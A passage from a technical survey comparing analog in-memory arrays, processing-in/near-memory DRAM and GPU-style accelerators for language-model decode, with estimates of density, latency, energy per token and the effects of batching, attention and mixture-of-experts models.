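Each of the two cells is off by 2 µS, which shifts its output by 0.08 before rounding. That is 13% of the first output and 80% of the second, which rounding then reduces to zero. Small outputs have the largest relative errors because they are differences between larger currents. In a real layer, hundreds of cells feed each column. Their random errors partly cancel, but so do the positive and negative products, so a longer column doesn't solve the problem.

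Narayanan and colleagues measured a typical error of 4.1% of the largest output, about what a digital chip would get with weights of 3 to 4 bits. Le Gallo gives the same range for Hermes, an earlier IBM chip.

Advocates answer that neural networks don't need more precision than this. According to *Phase Change Memory-based Hardware Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks*, also from IBM, most networks need only modest precision, such as 4 bits. Le Gallo's group also adds random noise to the weights during training, so that the network learns to tolerate the chip's errors. The noise may also help protect networks against adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. In experiments on Hermes, networks were harder to fool with such inputs.

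Ulmann and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that because each chip has its own pattern of errors, a model needs at least some fine-tuning on the particular system that will run it, and may need more when the chip's conductances drift. If they are right, an operator with thousands of chips couldn't simply copy a model onto all of them, as GPU operators do. Training with noise is meant to avoid this by producing one model that works on any chip whose errors are small enough.

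### Which memory to use

Five kinds of memory cell are the main candidates. In resistive RAM, the usual form of memristor, a voltage forms or breaks a thin conducting path through an insulating oxide. The conductance responds unevenly to voltage pulses, and Ulmann and colleagues describe designs that use only a small number of clearly separate states, such as 16.

A phase-change memory device contains a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and badly when they are disordered. IBM Research explains in a post on the Hermes chip that electrical pulses can set any mixture of the two states, and that the mixture remains when the power is off. Hermes uses four of these devices for each weight.

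Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, traps charge inside a transistor. The IBM–Micron prototype uses flash to store 16 levels. *MXFormer* (2026), a design from outside IBM, uses a related device, the charge-trap transistor, and claims near-digital accuracy without retraining, thanks to low-noise cells and high-precision output converters.

Electrochemical RAM works a little like a battery. A third terminal pushes ions into or out of a channel, which changes the channel's conductance in small, even steps. Such steps are useful mainly for training, where *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) lists noisy and asymmetric programming among the causes of lost accuracy. Finally, a gain cell stores charge on a capacitor that controls a transistor. The chip can read the cell without erasing it, but the charge soon leaks away.

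The table gives typical orders of magnitude, and individual devices can fall well outside these ranges. The figures for electrochemical RAM are the least certain because most come from single laboratory devices. Analog use also has stricter retention requirements, since a cell that still holds a readable 0 or 1 after ten years may have lost its exact conductance long before.

| Memory | Levels per cell | Write time | Writes before wear-out | Retention | Maturity |
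|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive RAM | About 16, far more in some laboratory devices | 10–100 ns per pulse, many pulses per weight | 10^5 to 10^9 | Years, but levels shift | Digital products; analog research chips |
| Phase-change | About 8 to 16 | About 100 ns per pulse, many pulses per weight | 10^6 to 10^9 | Years, but levels drift | Digital products; analog research chips |
| Flash | 16 | Microseconds to milliseconds, after erasing a whole block | 10^3 to 10^5 | Years | Mass-produced for storage; a few analog chips |
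| Electrochemical RAM | Hundreds in the laboratory | Nanoseconds to milliseconds | Above 10^6 in the laboratory | Seconds to months | Single devices and small arrays |
| Gain cell | About 8 to 16 | Nanoseconds | Practically unlimited | Milliseconds to seconds | Known digital circuit; analog use at an early stage |

Slow writing and low endurance are tolerable for weights that change only when the operator installs a new model. Density matters much more, and flash has a large lead here because manufacturers already stack it in many layers. Narayanan and colleagues report that their prototype holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, with converters and control circuits included. They list 410,000 for an earlier chip with a flat type of flash, 66,000 and 28,000 for two of IBM's phase-change chips, and 3,900 for a resistive-RAM chip.

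The same comparison includes a digital design that computes inside SRAM and stores 137,000 weights per square millimetre. IBM's usual objection to SRAM, which *Analog Foundation Models* (2025) repeats, is that its cells have almost stopped shrinking. That is a good argument for stacked flash, but it was a weak one for the earlier phase-change chips, which stored fewer weights in the same area than this SRAM design. *4K-memristor analog-grade passive crossbar circuit*, a study of memristor arrays, had already concluded that flat memory embedded in a chip could hardly hold the largest language models.

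### Why the weights should stay in place

In a weight-stationary design, the weights stay in place while the inputs and outputs move. Le Gallo's case for such designs starts with the energy digital chips use to fetch weights from DRAM. He adds that the energy used by digital arithmetic itself has levelled off at 0.1 to 0.2 picojoules per operation.

The claim that energy per operation has levelled off needs some qualification, because narrower number formats have continued to reduce that energy. NVIDIA's Rubin data centre has a peak of 14 TOPS/W at 4 bits, or about 0.07 picojoules per operation, including the power for cooling and networking.

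The case also rests on speed. A GPU needs large batches to be efficient, and an operator may have to make users wait while a batch fills. According to *Phase Change Memory-based Hardware Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks*, a chip that never moves weights can combine low latency with high throughput and high efficiency.

An analog in-memory chip has to hold the whole model. It can't stream weights in from external memory as a GPU does because, as Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) note, reprogramming its memory devices takes a lot of time and energy.

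As a rough estimate from the IBM–Micron figures, a chip holding 8 billion weights would need about 320 copies of the prototype's array block. These would cover about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, or roughly two dies of the largest size that standard equipment can print. At the density of IBM's denser phase-change chip, the same weights would take up about 118,000 square millimetres, more than a 300 mm wafer.

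Each array in the prototype has 48 tiers and reads them one at a time, taking 360 nanoseconds for each. One pass through all the weights would therefore take at least 17 microseconds. A Rubin GPU needs 208 microseconds to fetch 8 billion weights from its memory at 4 bits each, which is roughly the precision of the analog cells.

| Batch size | 320 analog blocks | One Rubin GPU, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
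| 1 | 17 µs | 208 µs |
| 12 | 207 µs | 208 µs |
| 100 | 1,730 µs | 208 µs |

These are lower limits for one decode step. They leave out attention, communication between blocks and start-up delays, and they assume that every array is always busy. Nobody has built such a system. By these estimates, the analog design is 12 times faster than the GPU for a single request, equally fast at a batch of 12, and 8 times slower at a batch of 100. This pattern follows from how the two designs work, because a GPU fetches the weights once for the whole batch, while an analog array has to repeat its read for every input vector.

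The analog design's energy advantage also shrinks with larger batches, though it doesn't disappear. At the prototype's measured 4.2 TOPS/W, the 16 billion operations for one token would take about 4 millijoules. The component figures for NVIDIA's A100, with 8-bit weights and leaving out the KV cache, give about 850 millijoules per token at batch 1 and 19 at batch 100. The advantage therefore falls from more than 200-fold to about fivefold, and the A100 dates from 2020.

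The estimate also shows why IBM insists on holding every weight. If a tenth of the weights stayed in ordinary memory, fetching them at Rubin's full bandwidth would take 21 microseconds, longer than reading the other nine-tenths in place. The step would take about twice as long unless the fetching and reading could overlap, and the system would also need a GPU's expensive memory.

All this favours devices that serve one user at a time. Le Gallo calls in-memory computing "arguably the only way" to run a large language model on something the size of a thumb drive. His group has also designed an analog accelerator to sit inside a larger chip. It would cover about 30 square millimetres and draw about 1 watt. The group estimates that it would be nearly as fast as high-end phone processors.

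Data centre operators have begun to use specialised accelerators for the fully connected layers of language models, in which every input has a weight for every output. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that analog chips could take over those layers, leaving scarce DRAM free for KV caches. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a general survey, similarly recommends analog arrays for inference with fixed weights, where one calibration serves many runs, provided the matrices are large enough to keep the arrays busy.

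### Fixed weights and attention

In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, the fixed weights are in a few large matrices. Some produce the queries, keys and values for attention, one processes the attention output, and the rest form the feed-forward network that follows. *Circuit and Architectural Challenges for Analog In-Memory Compute* (2024), an IBM tutorial, argues for storing these matrices in analog memory because fully connected layers dominate transformers.

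Fixed weights account for most of a language model's arithmetic only when the context is short. For each new token, Llama-3 8B performs about 16 billion operations with its fixed weights. Attention adds about 2 billion operations at a context of 4,000 tokens, but 67 billion at 128,000 tokens. At the longer context, an analog chip that sped up only the fixed layers would speed up less than a fifth of the arithmetic.

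Attention is a poor fit for the same arrays because both inputs to its multiplications change. The model multiplies the new token's query by the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to form a weighted sum of their values. Every token adds a key and a value in each layer, and a new request replaces them all. If a flash cell held part of a KV cache and a new request arrived every ten seconds, the chip would rewrite that cell 8,640 times a day. A cell that lasts for 10,000 writes would wear out in little more than a day. Phase-change memory could last for years at this rate, but the chip would still have to write each new key and value with a series of pulses before it could produce the next token.

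Most designs therefore combine analog and digital circuits. *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) describes the usual split, in which analog arrays, which typically have an effective precision of 3 to 8 bits, do the multiplications that can tolerate errors, while digital units handle sensitive layers and nonlinear functions. The activations have to be converted each time they move between the two kinds of circuit.

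Other designs compute attention in analog. *ROMER* (2026) stores cached keys and values as conductances, like weights. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) instead uses gain cells, which the chip can rewrite with little energy for each new token.

### Mixture-of-experts models on stacked memory

Stacked memory can hold many weights but can't use them all at once, because the tiers of an array share their converters. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar imbalance. They replace each feed-forward network with several smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model must store every expert but uses only a fraction of them at a time.

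IBM's idea is to put each expert on its own tier. Suppose that a feed-forward network fills 16 tiers of an array. A dense model needs all of it for every token, which takes 16 reads, one after the other. If the 16 tiers hold 16 experts and the router picks two, the array needs only two reads. The unused experts take up space in the stack but cost no time and almost no energy. (If several tokens need experts in the same array, though, they have to wait their turn.)

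Büchel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by simulation in *Nature Computational Science*. They modelled dense and mixture-of-experts language models on a generic analog system with stacked non-volatile memory, rather than on a particular chip. The mixture-of-experts models scaled better. According to Le Gallo, who presented the results, the simulated system reached up to 20 times the throughput per unit of chip area of an A100, and up to 1,000 times its energy efficiency. In a simulation of accuracy with noise at the level of the Hermes chip, a model trained to handle that noise produced results within 1% of the software version on a standard collection of Wikipedia text.

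The factor of 1,000 depends heavily on what the GPU was doing. An A100 running at its 16-bit peak achieves about 0.8 TOPS/W, so a chip 1,000 times as efficient would have to reach 800 TOPS/W. The highest figure in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison of recent in-memory chips is 63 TOPS/W, for the digital SRAM design. But an A100 decoding for a single user with 16-bit weights reaches only about 0.005 TOPS/W, because it spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. A thousand times that is 5 TOPS/W, roughly what IBM's arrays have achieved in measurements. A 1,000-fold advantage is therefore plausible over a GPU limited by memory, but the advantage would be much smaller over one processing a large batch.

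When Büchel and colleagues published their simulation, nobody had shown an analog array on stacked flash at close to the required density. The IBM–Micron prototype, which can hold 24 million weights, has now done so with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights would need about 40,000 times the prototype's capacity and nearly three 300 mm wafers' worth of silicon. That area may shrink considerably, since the flash cells cover only about a twentieth of the prototype's counted area, and converters and control circuits take up most of the rest. Even so, *Tile Efficiency Is Not System Efficiency*, an IBM talk, singles out mixture-of-experts models as a case where it is difficult to keep every weight in place.

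## The case for digital logic in or next to memory

Analog arrays keep the weights in place, but they introduce errors into their results, and most handle attention badly. Digital circuits in or next to a memory chip can avoid much of the same data movement and still calculate exactly. The main advocates are memory makers, above all Samsung and SK Hynix, and start-ups such as d-Matrix and Axelera AI, which build arithmetic circuits into SRAM. Ma and Patterson also want logic closer to memory, but for data centres they want it on a separate die.

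### Bandwidth that never reaches the pins

A DRAM die is divided into banks, often 16, each with its own grid of cells and circuits for reading a row. The banks share one set of connections to the outside, so in ordinary use only one can send data at a time. Processing-in-memory (PIM) puts a small arithmetic unit next to each bank or pair of banks. All the banks can then read at the same time, and only the results have to leave the die.

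SK Hynix's version, GDDR6-AiM, is based on graphics-card memory. Each die can move 32 GB/s through its pins and 512 GB/s between its 16 banks and their arithmetic units (Kwon, 2023, *Cost effective LLM inference solution using SK hynix's AiM (Accelerator-in-Memory)*). To multiply a matrix by a vector, PIM designs typically send the whole vector to every unit and give each bank a different part of the matrix, according to *Sieve* (2026), a proposal for running mixture-of-experts models on PIM. Every nanosecond, each unit in GDDR6-AiM reads 16 weights of 16 bits, multiplies them by 16 inputs and adds up the products.

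A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights takes up 33.5 MB. Reading it through the pins of one memory die takes about a millisecond, while processing it inside the die takes 66 microseconds. When the processing happens inside, only the inputs and outputs cross the pins, about 16 KB in total.

Putting digital logic in or next to memory should save energy too. Wittig (2026), in *Processor Memory Integration*, a talk from AMD's research division, said that moving data, mostly sideways across the dies, can account for 90% of HBM's power. He said PIM could cut access energy by over 85% compared with HBM2. Kim, Ro and colleagues (2023), in *Samsung PIM/PNM for Transformer based AI*, simulated a mobile processor running GPT-2 and found that reading the memory cells took 18% of the power and carrying the data to the processor took 62%.

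PIM's weakness is that its units do very little arithmetic. GDDR6-AiM performs 512 billion operations per second on 512 GB/s of data, or one per byte. A 16-bit matrix-vector multiplication needs exactly that much, so a batch of two input vectors takes twice as long as one, as it does on an analog array. GDDR6-AiM's internal bandwidth is 16 times its external bandwidth, so a GPU whose memory had the same pins would match its speed at a batch of about 16. Samsung's HBM-PIM has a ratio of 4, so a GPU with ordinary HBM matches it at a batch of about 4.

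### Results on real hardware

Samsung's HBM-PIM, also known as Aquabolt-XL, dates from 2021. Samsung replaced the bottom four dies in a stack of eight DRAM dies with processing-in-memory (PIM) dies, according to *Samsung Demos In-Memory Processing* (Wheeler, 2021). For four such stacks, Patel and Singh give an internal bandwidth of 4.92 TB/s and an external bandwidth of 1.23 TB/s. In an early test on an FPGA card (an FPGA is a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture), Samsung (2021) reported almost 2.5 times the performance and over 60% less energy.

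Samsung later had 96 of AMD's MI100 GPUs built with this memory. Kim and colleagues at Samsung ran GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on one of them and compared it with the same GPU using normal HBM. The PIM version was 2.2 to 2.3 times faster and 1.8 to 2.2 times as energy-efficient. The comparison is unusually clean because only the memory differs, but the GPU dates from 2020 and the prompt had just 32 tokens.

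PIM gave little more than twice the speed with four times the bandwidth because it speeds up only part of the work. When the same team profiled GPT-J on an A100, matrix-vector multiplication took 82% of the computing time. Making that part four times faster would cut the total to 39% of the original, a 2.6-fold speedup.

SK Hynix's prototype card, AiMX, holds 16 packages of GDDR6-AiM and runs them at a sixth of their normal data rate. Kwon explains that the full-speed results come from a detailed performance model, which the company checked against the slower card. Patel and Singh credit the prototype with about 330 tokens per second on OPT-6.7B at batch 1. That would require reading 13.4 GB of weights 330 times a second, or 4.4 TB/s, but the prototype's banks can supply at most 2.7 TB/s, so the figure probably comes from the full-speed model.

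| Hardware | Workload | Baseline | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM-PIM on one MI100 | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Same GPU, normal HBM | 2.2 to 2.3 times | 1.8 to 2.2 times as efficient |
| HBM-PIM on 32 and 64 MI100s | Mixture-of-experts version of the T5 language model | Same GPUs, normal HBM | 2.1 to 2.7 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times as efficient |
| LPDDR5X-PIM on a Samsung edge chip | Llama-3.1-8B decode, 4-bit weights | Same chip, normal LPDDR5X | 3.0 times | Simulated only, for an earlier design |
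| AiMX prototype server | OPT-13B | Unspecified GPU system | Over 10 times | One-fifth of the power |

The last row comes from Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Unveils First Prototype of Generative AI Accelerator Card 'AiMX'*. Ten times the speed at a fifth of the power would mean one-fiftieth of the energy per token, but this claim means little without knowing which GPU was used for comparison and its batch size.

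The French company UPMEM took a more general approach, with memory modules that contain thousands of small programmable processors, each with its own 64 MB of DRAM. The processors have no floating-point hardware and do most multiplication in software. In *Benchmarking a New Paradigm* (2021), Gómez-Luna and colleagues ran 16 workloads on a system with 2,556 of these processors. The system beat an NVIDIA Titan V GPU on ten of them, but the GPU was faster at matrix-vector multiplication, the operation language models use most.

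### Arithmetic inside SRAM

Digital compute-in-SRAM goes further than PIM by placing the arithmetic within the memory array. The cells hold the bits of the weights, and the chip feeds in the inputs one bit at a time. A logic gate beside each cell multiplies the two bits, giving 1 only if both are 1. A tree of adders sums the results down the column, and the circuit shifts each sum according to the input bit's place value before adding it to the total. Because the arithmetic is digital, the circuit needs no converters and the answer is exact.

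These arrays have some of the best efficiency figures in the field. The digital SRAM design in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison reaches 63 TOPS/W. Such figures usually describe an array that already contains its weights. At the SRAM design's density of 137,000 weights per square millimetre, a model with 8 billion weights would need nearly 70 dies of the largest standard size. A system with fewer dies has to load weights from DRAM, use them and overwrite them.

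Suppose each weight has 8 bits and takes 105 picojoules to load, the figure for HBM on an A100. The efficiency then depends on how many input vectors the chip processes with each weight before replacing it.

| Uses per loaded weight | Efficiency including the load |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 TOPS/W |
| 100 | 1.8 TOPS/W |
| 1,000 | 15 TOPS/W |
| 10,000 | 47 TOPS/W |
| Weights never leave | 63 TOPS/W |

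At batch 1, the efficient arithmetic makes almost no difference. More efficient DRAM would help, but even cutting its energy per byte to a quarter would raise the first row only to about 0.08.

IBM's NorthPole and Groq's chips avoid the reload by spreading a whole model across the SRAM of many chips. Ma and Patterson argue that this doesn't scale, because language models outgrew the on-chip memory of both Groq and Cerebras, and both companies had to add external DRAM. d-Matrix included both kinds of memory from the start. The company lists its Corsair card with 2 GB of SRAM and up to 256 GB of DRAM, so the 8-billion-weight model would fit in the SRAM of four cards at 8 bits per weight. A much larger model needs more cards or has to read its weights from DRAM, as in the upper rows of the table.

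### Why Ma and Patterson prefer a separate die

Ma and Patterson accept that PIM has more bandwidth than PNM and uses less energy to move data. They estimate that PIM offers 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, and PNM 2 to 5 times. They still think PNM is better for language models in data centres, mainly because of how the logic affects the memory and the software.

| | PIM (same die) | PNM (separate die) |
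|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt | 5 to 10 times standard | 2 to 5 times standard |
| Data each unit can reach | 32 to 64 MB | 16 to 32 GB |
| Memory density | Lower, because logic takes up space | Unchanged |
| Logic | Slow and power-hungry if built in a DRAM process | Built in a logic process |
| Heat and power | Very tight limits | Looser limits |
| Memory price | Special, low-volume product | Commodity product |

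Manufacturers optimise DRAM processes for cells that hold their charge, which makes the transistors poor for logic. Kiyawat, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Sangam*, say that logic takes up ten times as much area in a DRAM process as in a logic process and runs at a lower clock speed. They also say that earlier PIM designs lost 25 to 75% of their memory density. Samsung's MI100s, for example, have 24 GB of memory instead of the usual 32 GB. In a data centre, the reduced capacity leaves less room for KV caches, which limits the batch size.

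Processing-in-memory (PIM) is hard to program because it splits a model across many small memory banks. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would occupy 16,000 to 31,000 banks, but only 31 to 63 of the larger units that processing-near-memory (PNM) allows. With PIM, programmers have to divide every matrix so that the pieces rarely need to exchange data, and few operations divide well. Ma and Patterson say that in their experience this makes PIM too hard to use for language models in data centres.

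Fewer measurements support their preferred alternative. Samsung's PNM module, for instance, would attach to a server through CXL, a standard for adding memory over the connection that expansion cards use. Kim and colleagues at Samsung expected one module to be 2.9 times as energy-efficient as a GPU on OPT-13B, with 11% lower throughput, but the module was still a concept. Marvell and SK Hynix have demonstrated a CXL card with 16 Arm processor cores. Its bandwidth is only 200 GB/s, about a hundredth of a Rubin GPU's, so its advantage is extra memory capacity for long contexts.

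### The PIM designers' reply

PIM designers say their chips don't have to run the whole model. Batching helps a GPU with the fully connected layers but not with attention, so attention takes a larger share of the time as the batch grows. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SK hynix AI-Specific Computing Memory Solution*, therefore propose running attention on PIM and the rest on the GPU whenever the batch is larger than 1.

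They also have a way to divide the KV cache, which grows with every token, among memory banks. Attention multiplies the query by one whole key at a time, so each new key goes into a single bank. It also computes a weighted sum of the values over all tokens, separately for each position in the vector, so each new value vector is split across all the banks. Each bank can then do most of its additions locally.

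The evidence for the combined system is thin so far. SK Hynix compared it with an H100 on OPT-30B, but the figures came from an in-house model because the new cards weren't ready. In September 2025, the company ran a live demonstration with four AiMX cards and two H100s, but its description gave no speed or energy figures (SK Hynix, 2025). Patel and Singh report that AttAcc, an academic design of the same kind, reached up to 2.81 times the performance of a conventional system with equal memory capacity on a model with 175 billion parameters.

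Newer models suit PIM less well. Attention uses many sets of queries, called heads. In GPT-3, each head has its own keys and values, so attention needs about one operation per byte of cache. In Llama-3 8B, four heads share the same keys and values, so it needs about four. A GPU can read the cache once and use it for all four heads, but a PIM unit that performs one operation per byte takes four times as long to process the same cache. The speed advantage of GDDR6-AiM would fall from 16-fold to fourfold, and that of HBM-PIM would disappear, though both could still save energy. Kim and colleagues at SK Hynix list matrix-matrix arithmetic for shared heads and batches as an option for future chips.

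Mixture-of-experts models strengthen the case for PIM. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and picks eight for each token, so in a batch of 100, each expert gets about three tokens on average. With so few tokens per expert, PIM can compete even on fixed weights. Large operators can raise that average by spreading the experts over many GPUs and batching thousands of requests together.

Kiyawat and colleagues try to fix the hardware instead. They move the arithmetic to a separate logic die, connect it to several DRAM dies in the same package and keep access to every bank at once. The logic die has room for proper matrix units, so their design, Sangam, can handle moderate batches. Using a model of the design, they estimate 6.4 to 10.3 times the decode throughput of an H100, depending on the language model. Sangam was published two months before Ma and Patterson's paper and is PNM by their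 definition. It supports their view that the logic should be on a separate die from the memory, but suggests that PNM need not give up most of the internal bandwidth.

### Why phones are different

Ma and Patterson find PIM more plausible on phones, where models are smaller, contexts are shorter and a single user means a batch of one. Memory bandwidth is also scarce there. Kim and colleagues at SK Hynix calculate that a model with 13 billion 8-bit weights needs 130 GB/s to produce ten tokens per second. A package of fast LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM used in phones, supplies 76.8 GB/s.

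Samsung's newest results support this conclusion. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it presented LPDDR5X-PIM, with an internal bandwidth of 614 GB/s. ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that decode speed on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 27.0 to 81.3 tokens per second. Total run time fell by a smaller factor, from 12.3 to 5.4 seconds, which is consistent with about 2 seconds of prefill that PIM didn't shorten.

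The gain was threefold, although the bandwidth was eight times as high. The 4-bit weights take up about 4 GB, so even the slower run needed more bandwidth than one package has. The test system must therefore have had at least two packages, which means the faster run used at most about a quarter of the peak PIM bandwidth. Better software might use some of the rest.

Software is a problem on phones too. The main processor still handles prefill and works best when weights are scattered across the memory as usual, while PIM needs each bank to hold particular pieces. The simplest solution is to store the model twice, but phones have little memory to spare. *PIM-SHERPA* (2026) describes software that avoids the second copy on a commercial device. It uses about 48% less memory than duplication and preserves PIM's speedup.

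Phone makers would also be buying arithmetic hardware from a memory supplier. ServeTheHome expects them to want a second supplier, which requires a common standard. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, is still finalising one for the next generation, LPDDR6-PIM.

### Stacked logic and stacked flash

Every HBM stack rests on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Designers could add arithmetic there without changing the DRAM dies. Ma and Patterson expect this design to match the bandwidth of ordinary HBM at a third to a half of the power, because the data travels a shorter distance. Design & Reuse describes custom HBM from SK Hynix that moves some functions of a GPU or other accelerator into the base die. This is a step in the same direction, but it doesn't mean that the base die runs attention.

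More ambitious designs stack DRAM directly on a processor with many more vertical connections. This could raise bandwidth and save power, but it leaves less surface for heat to escape through. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, which slows decode only a little. Kiyawat and colleagues doubt that the connections can be dense enough. They say that even the fourfold increase in density in one earlier proposal isn't enough to use every memory bank at once.

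High-bandwidth flash (HBF) addresses capacity. It stacks flash dies in the way that HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson give these approximate figures:

| One stack | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Power | Read delay | Smallest read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBF | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | Under 80 W | Microseconds | 4,096 bytes |
| HBM4 | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 10 to 100 ns | 32 bytes |

Two stacks of high-bandwidth flash (HBF) could hold a trillion 8-bit weights, a job that would take 21 stacks of HBM4. Reading a byte from HBF may take up to twice as much energy as reading it from HBM4, so any energy saving has to come from using fewer accelerators and less communication between them. Reading a full stack takes about 0.3 seconds, so HBF suits mixture-of-experts models, which don't use most of their weights for any one token. Flash wears out too quickly for KV caches, but it could store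 data that changes slowly, such as a code database.

SanDisk proposed high-bandwidth flash (HBF), and SK Hynix later joined its development. SK Hynix lists stacked flash of this kind among its planned storage products. SanDisk said in 2025 that it aimed to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2026.

| Technology | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| UPMEM modules | On sale |
| Digital compute-in-SRAM chips | On sale from several start-ups |
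| Samsung HBM-PIM | Working research systems |
| SK Hynix AiMX | Working prototype cards |
| Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM | Announced as a product, with working silicon |
| CXL cards with processors | Announced and demonstrated |
| Custom HBM base dies | Announced |
| Full language-model arithmetic on the base die | Proposed |
| DRAM stacked on a large AI processor | Proposed |
| High-bandwidth flash | Announced, with first samples due in late 2026 |

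## The case for staying with GPU-style accelerators

Most large language models still run on GPUs or TPUs, and many researchers expect that to continue, though they don't necessarily think these chips are good at decode. Patel and Singh describe decode as limited by memory, but call GPUs the flexible default and expect PIM to complement them. Ma and Patterson call GPUs and TPUs inefficient for decode, but their proposals mostly change the memory and network around a digital processor. (Both work at Google, which designs TPUs.) NVIDIA also argues for GPUs, which it sells.

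The case has five parts. Operators can share each weight fetch among many requests, number formats keep getting narrower, models change too quickly for specialised chips, developers have built their software around GPUs, and the incumbents can buy or copy whatever works.

### Batching and its limits

When a GPU decodes for a batch of requests, it fetches each weight once for all of them. The energy per token is roughly

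E = (e × W) / B + e × K + A,

where e is the energy to fetch one byte, W is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the batch size, K is the size of one request's KV cache, and A is the energy for arithmetic. As the batch grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the other two stay the same.

The table applies this formula to a model with 8 GB of weights and the dimensions of Llama-3 8B. It uses the A100's energy figures and a Rubin GPU's memory capacity.

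| Batch size | Energy per token, 4,000 tokens of context | Energy per token, 128,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 J | 2.7 J |
| 16 | 0.12 J | 1.9 J |
| 500 | 0.07 J | Doesn't fit on one GPU |

Batching cuts the energy per token 13-fold with the short context but by less than a third with the long one, where the GPU has room for only 16 requests.

Better software and model design can also reduce the memory and bandwidth the cache needs. Patel and Singh report that multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses keys and values, making the cache roughly a tenth the size it is with the original form of attention. Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the large model fetches its weights and cache only a third as often per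 token. This suits GPUs because most of their arithmetic units are idle during decode. An analog array or a simple PIM unit gains less because it has little spare arithmetic capacity for the extra tokens.

Strict deadlines are a harder problem for GPUs. A user who wants 400 tokens per second needs a new token every 2.5 milliseconds, and in that time a Rubin GPU can read at most 48 GB, a sixth of its memory. Reading the example model's weights uses 8 GB of that. The remaining 40 GB is enough for the caches of about 74 requests with 4,000 tokens of context each, but only two requests with 128,000 each.

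*Nvidia Inference* (2026), a technical blog post, points out that mixture-of-experts models weaken the batching argument further. In DeepSeek-V3, an average expert processes only one thirty-second of the batch. A Rubin GPU needs a batch of about 456 to keep its arithmetic units busy on a dense layer, so it needs about 14,600 to keep them busy on the experts. Large operators can pool that many requests, but a small company running its own model probably can't.

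The strength of the argument therefore depends on what people use language models for. NVIDIA itself distinguishes work such as document processing and content moderation, where operators can use large batches, from coding assistants, voice systems and agents, where users notice delays. Agents are particularly difficult because they call a model many times in a row, with a context that grows at each step.

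### Narrower numbers

GPU makers have also reduced the number of bits that have to move for each value. NVIDIA's A100 did most AI work at 16 bits. The H100 added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the Blackwell generation, including the B200, added 4-bit. Going from 16 to 4 bits cuts the energy for fetching a weight by a factor of four at any batch size.

Weights tolerate low precision well. GPTQ compresses them to 3 or 4 bits with very little loss of accuracy, and takes only a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion parameters. Activations are more difficult. In models above about 6.7 billion parameters, a few channels produce values around a hundred times larger than the rest. If a signed 8-bit scale has to cover these outliers, a typical value is only about one step from zero. Programmers deal with this by keeping the unusual channels at higher precision, or by rescaling so that the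 weights absorb part of the spread. A GPU can adopt either method through software, whereas the designers of an analog array largely fix the range and resolution of its converters in advance.

But GPUs' rivals also benefit from lower precision. An SRAM chip can hold twice as many weights at 4 bits as at 8, and a PIM bank can read twice as many per second. Analog arrays, whose errors limit them to about 3 or 4 bits of precision, are at less of a disadvantage in accuracy when the digital alternative uses 4. The gains from lowering precision will also run out, since a weight can't have fewer than one bit.

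### How fast GPUs are improving

The table below divides the peak speeds in NVIDIA's data sheets, without counting sparsity, by each chip's power limit. Rubin's limit comes from unofficial reports of 1,800 to 2,300 watts, repeated in *NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a page from the cloud company Vast.ai. The lower figure fits better with NVIDIA's plan for a data centre that uses 2,500 watts per GPU in total.

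| GPU | TOPS/W, 16-bit | TOPS/W, 8-bit | TOPS/W, 4-bit | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.78 | 1.6 (integers) | – | 2.0 TB/s | 5.1 GB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 2.8 | – | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 GB/s |
| B200 (2024) | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9 | 8.0 TB/s | 8.0 GB/s |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 | 19.2 TB/s | 8.3–10.7 GB/s |
| Yearly factor, 2020–2026 | 1.14–1.19 | 1.30–1.36 | – | 1.45 | 1.08–1.13 |

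(A dash means that the chip has no floating-point format of that width.)

Operations per joule rose by a factor of 20 to 25 from the A100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits, or about 1.65 to 1.7 per year. Narrower number formats account for a factor of four, and everything else for a factor of five to six. At 16 bits, efficiency seems to have stopped improving after the B200.

For decode, bandwidth per watt matters more, and it has at best doubled in six years. Shrinking weights from 16 to 4 bits also quadruples the number of weights read per joule, bringing the total gain to a factor of 6.5 to 8.4. That is a large improvement, but on a logarithmic scale about two-thirds to three-quarters of it comes from using fewer bits, which GPU makers can't repeat many times.

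Total bandwidth has grown faster, partly because NVIDIA has put more HBM stacks on each GPU. Ma and Patterson list five for the A100 and eight for Rubin. They also find that HBM's price per unit of bandwidth rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary DRAM fell. GPU makers can keep adding HBM to relieve the memory bottleneck, but at a rising price.

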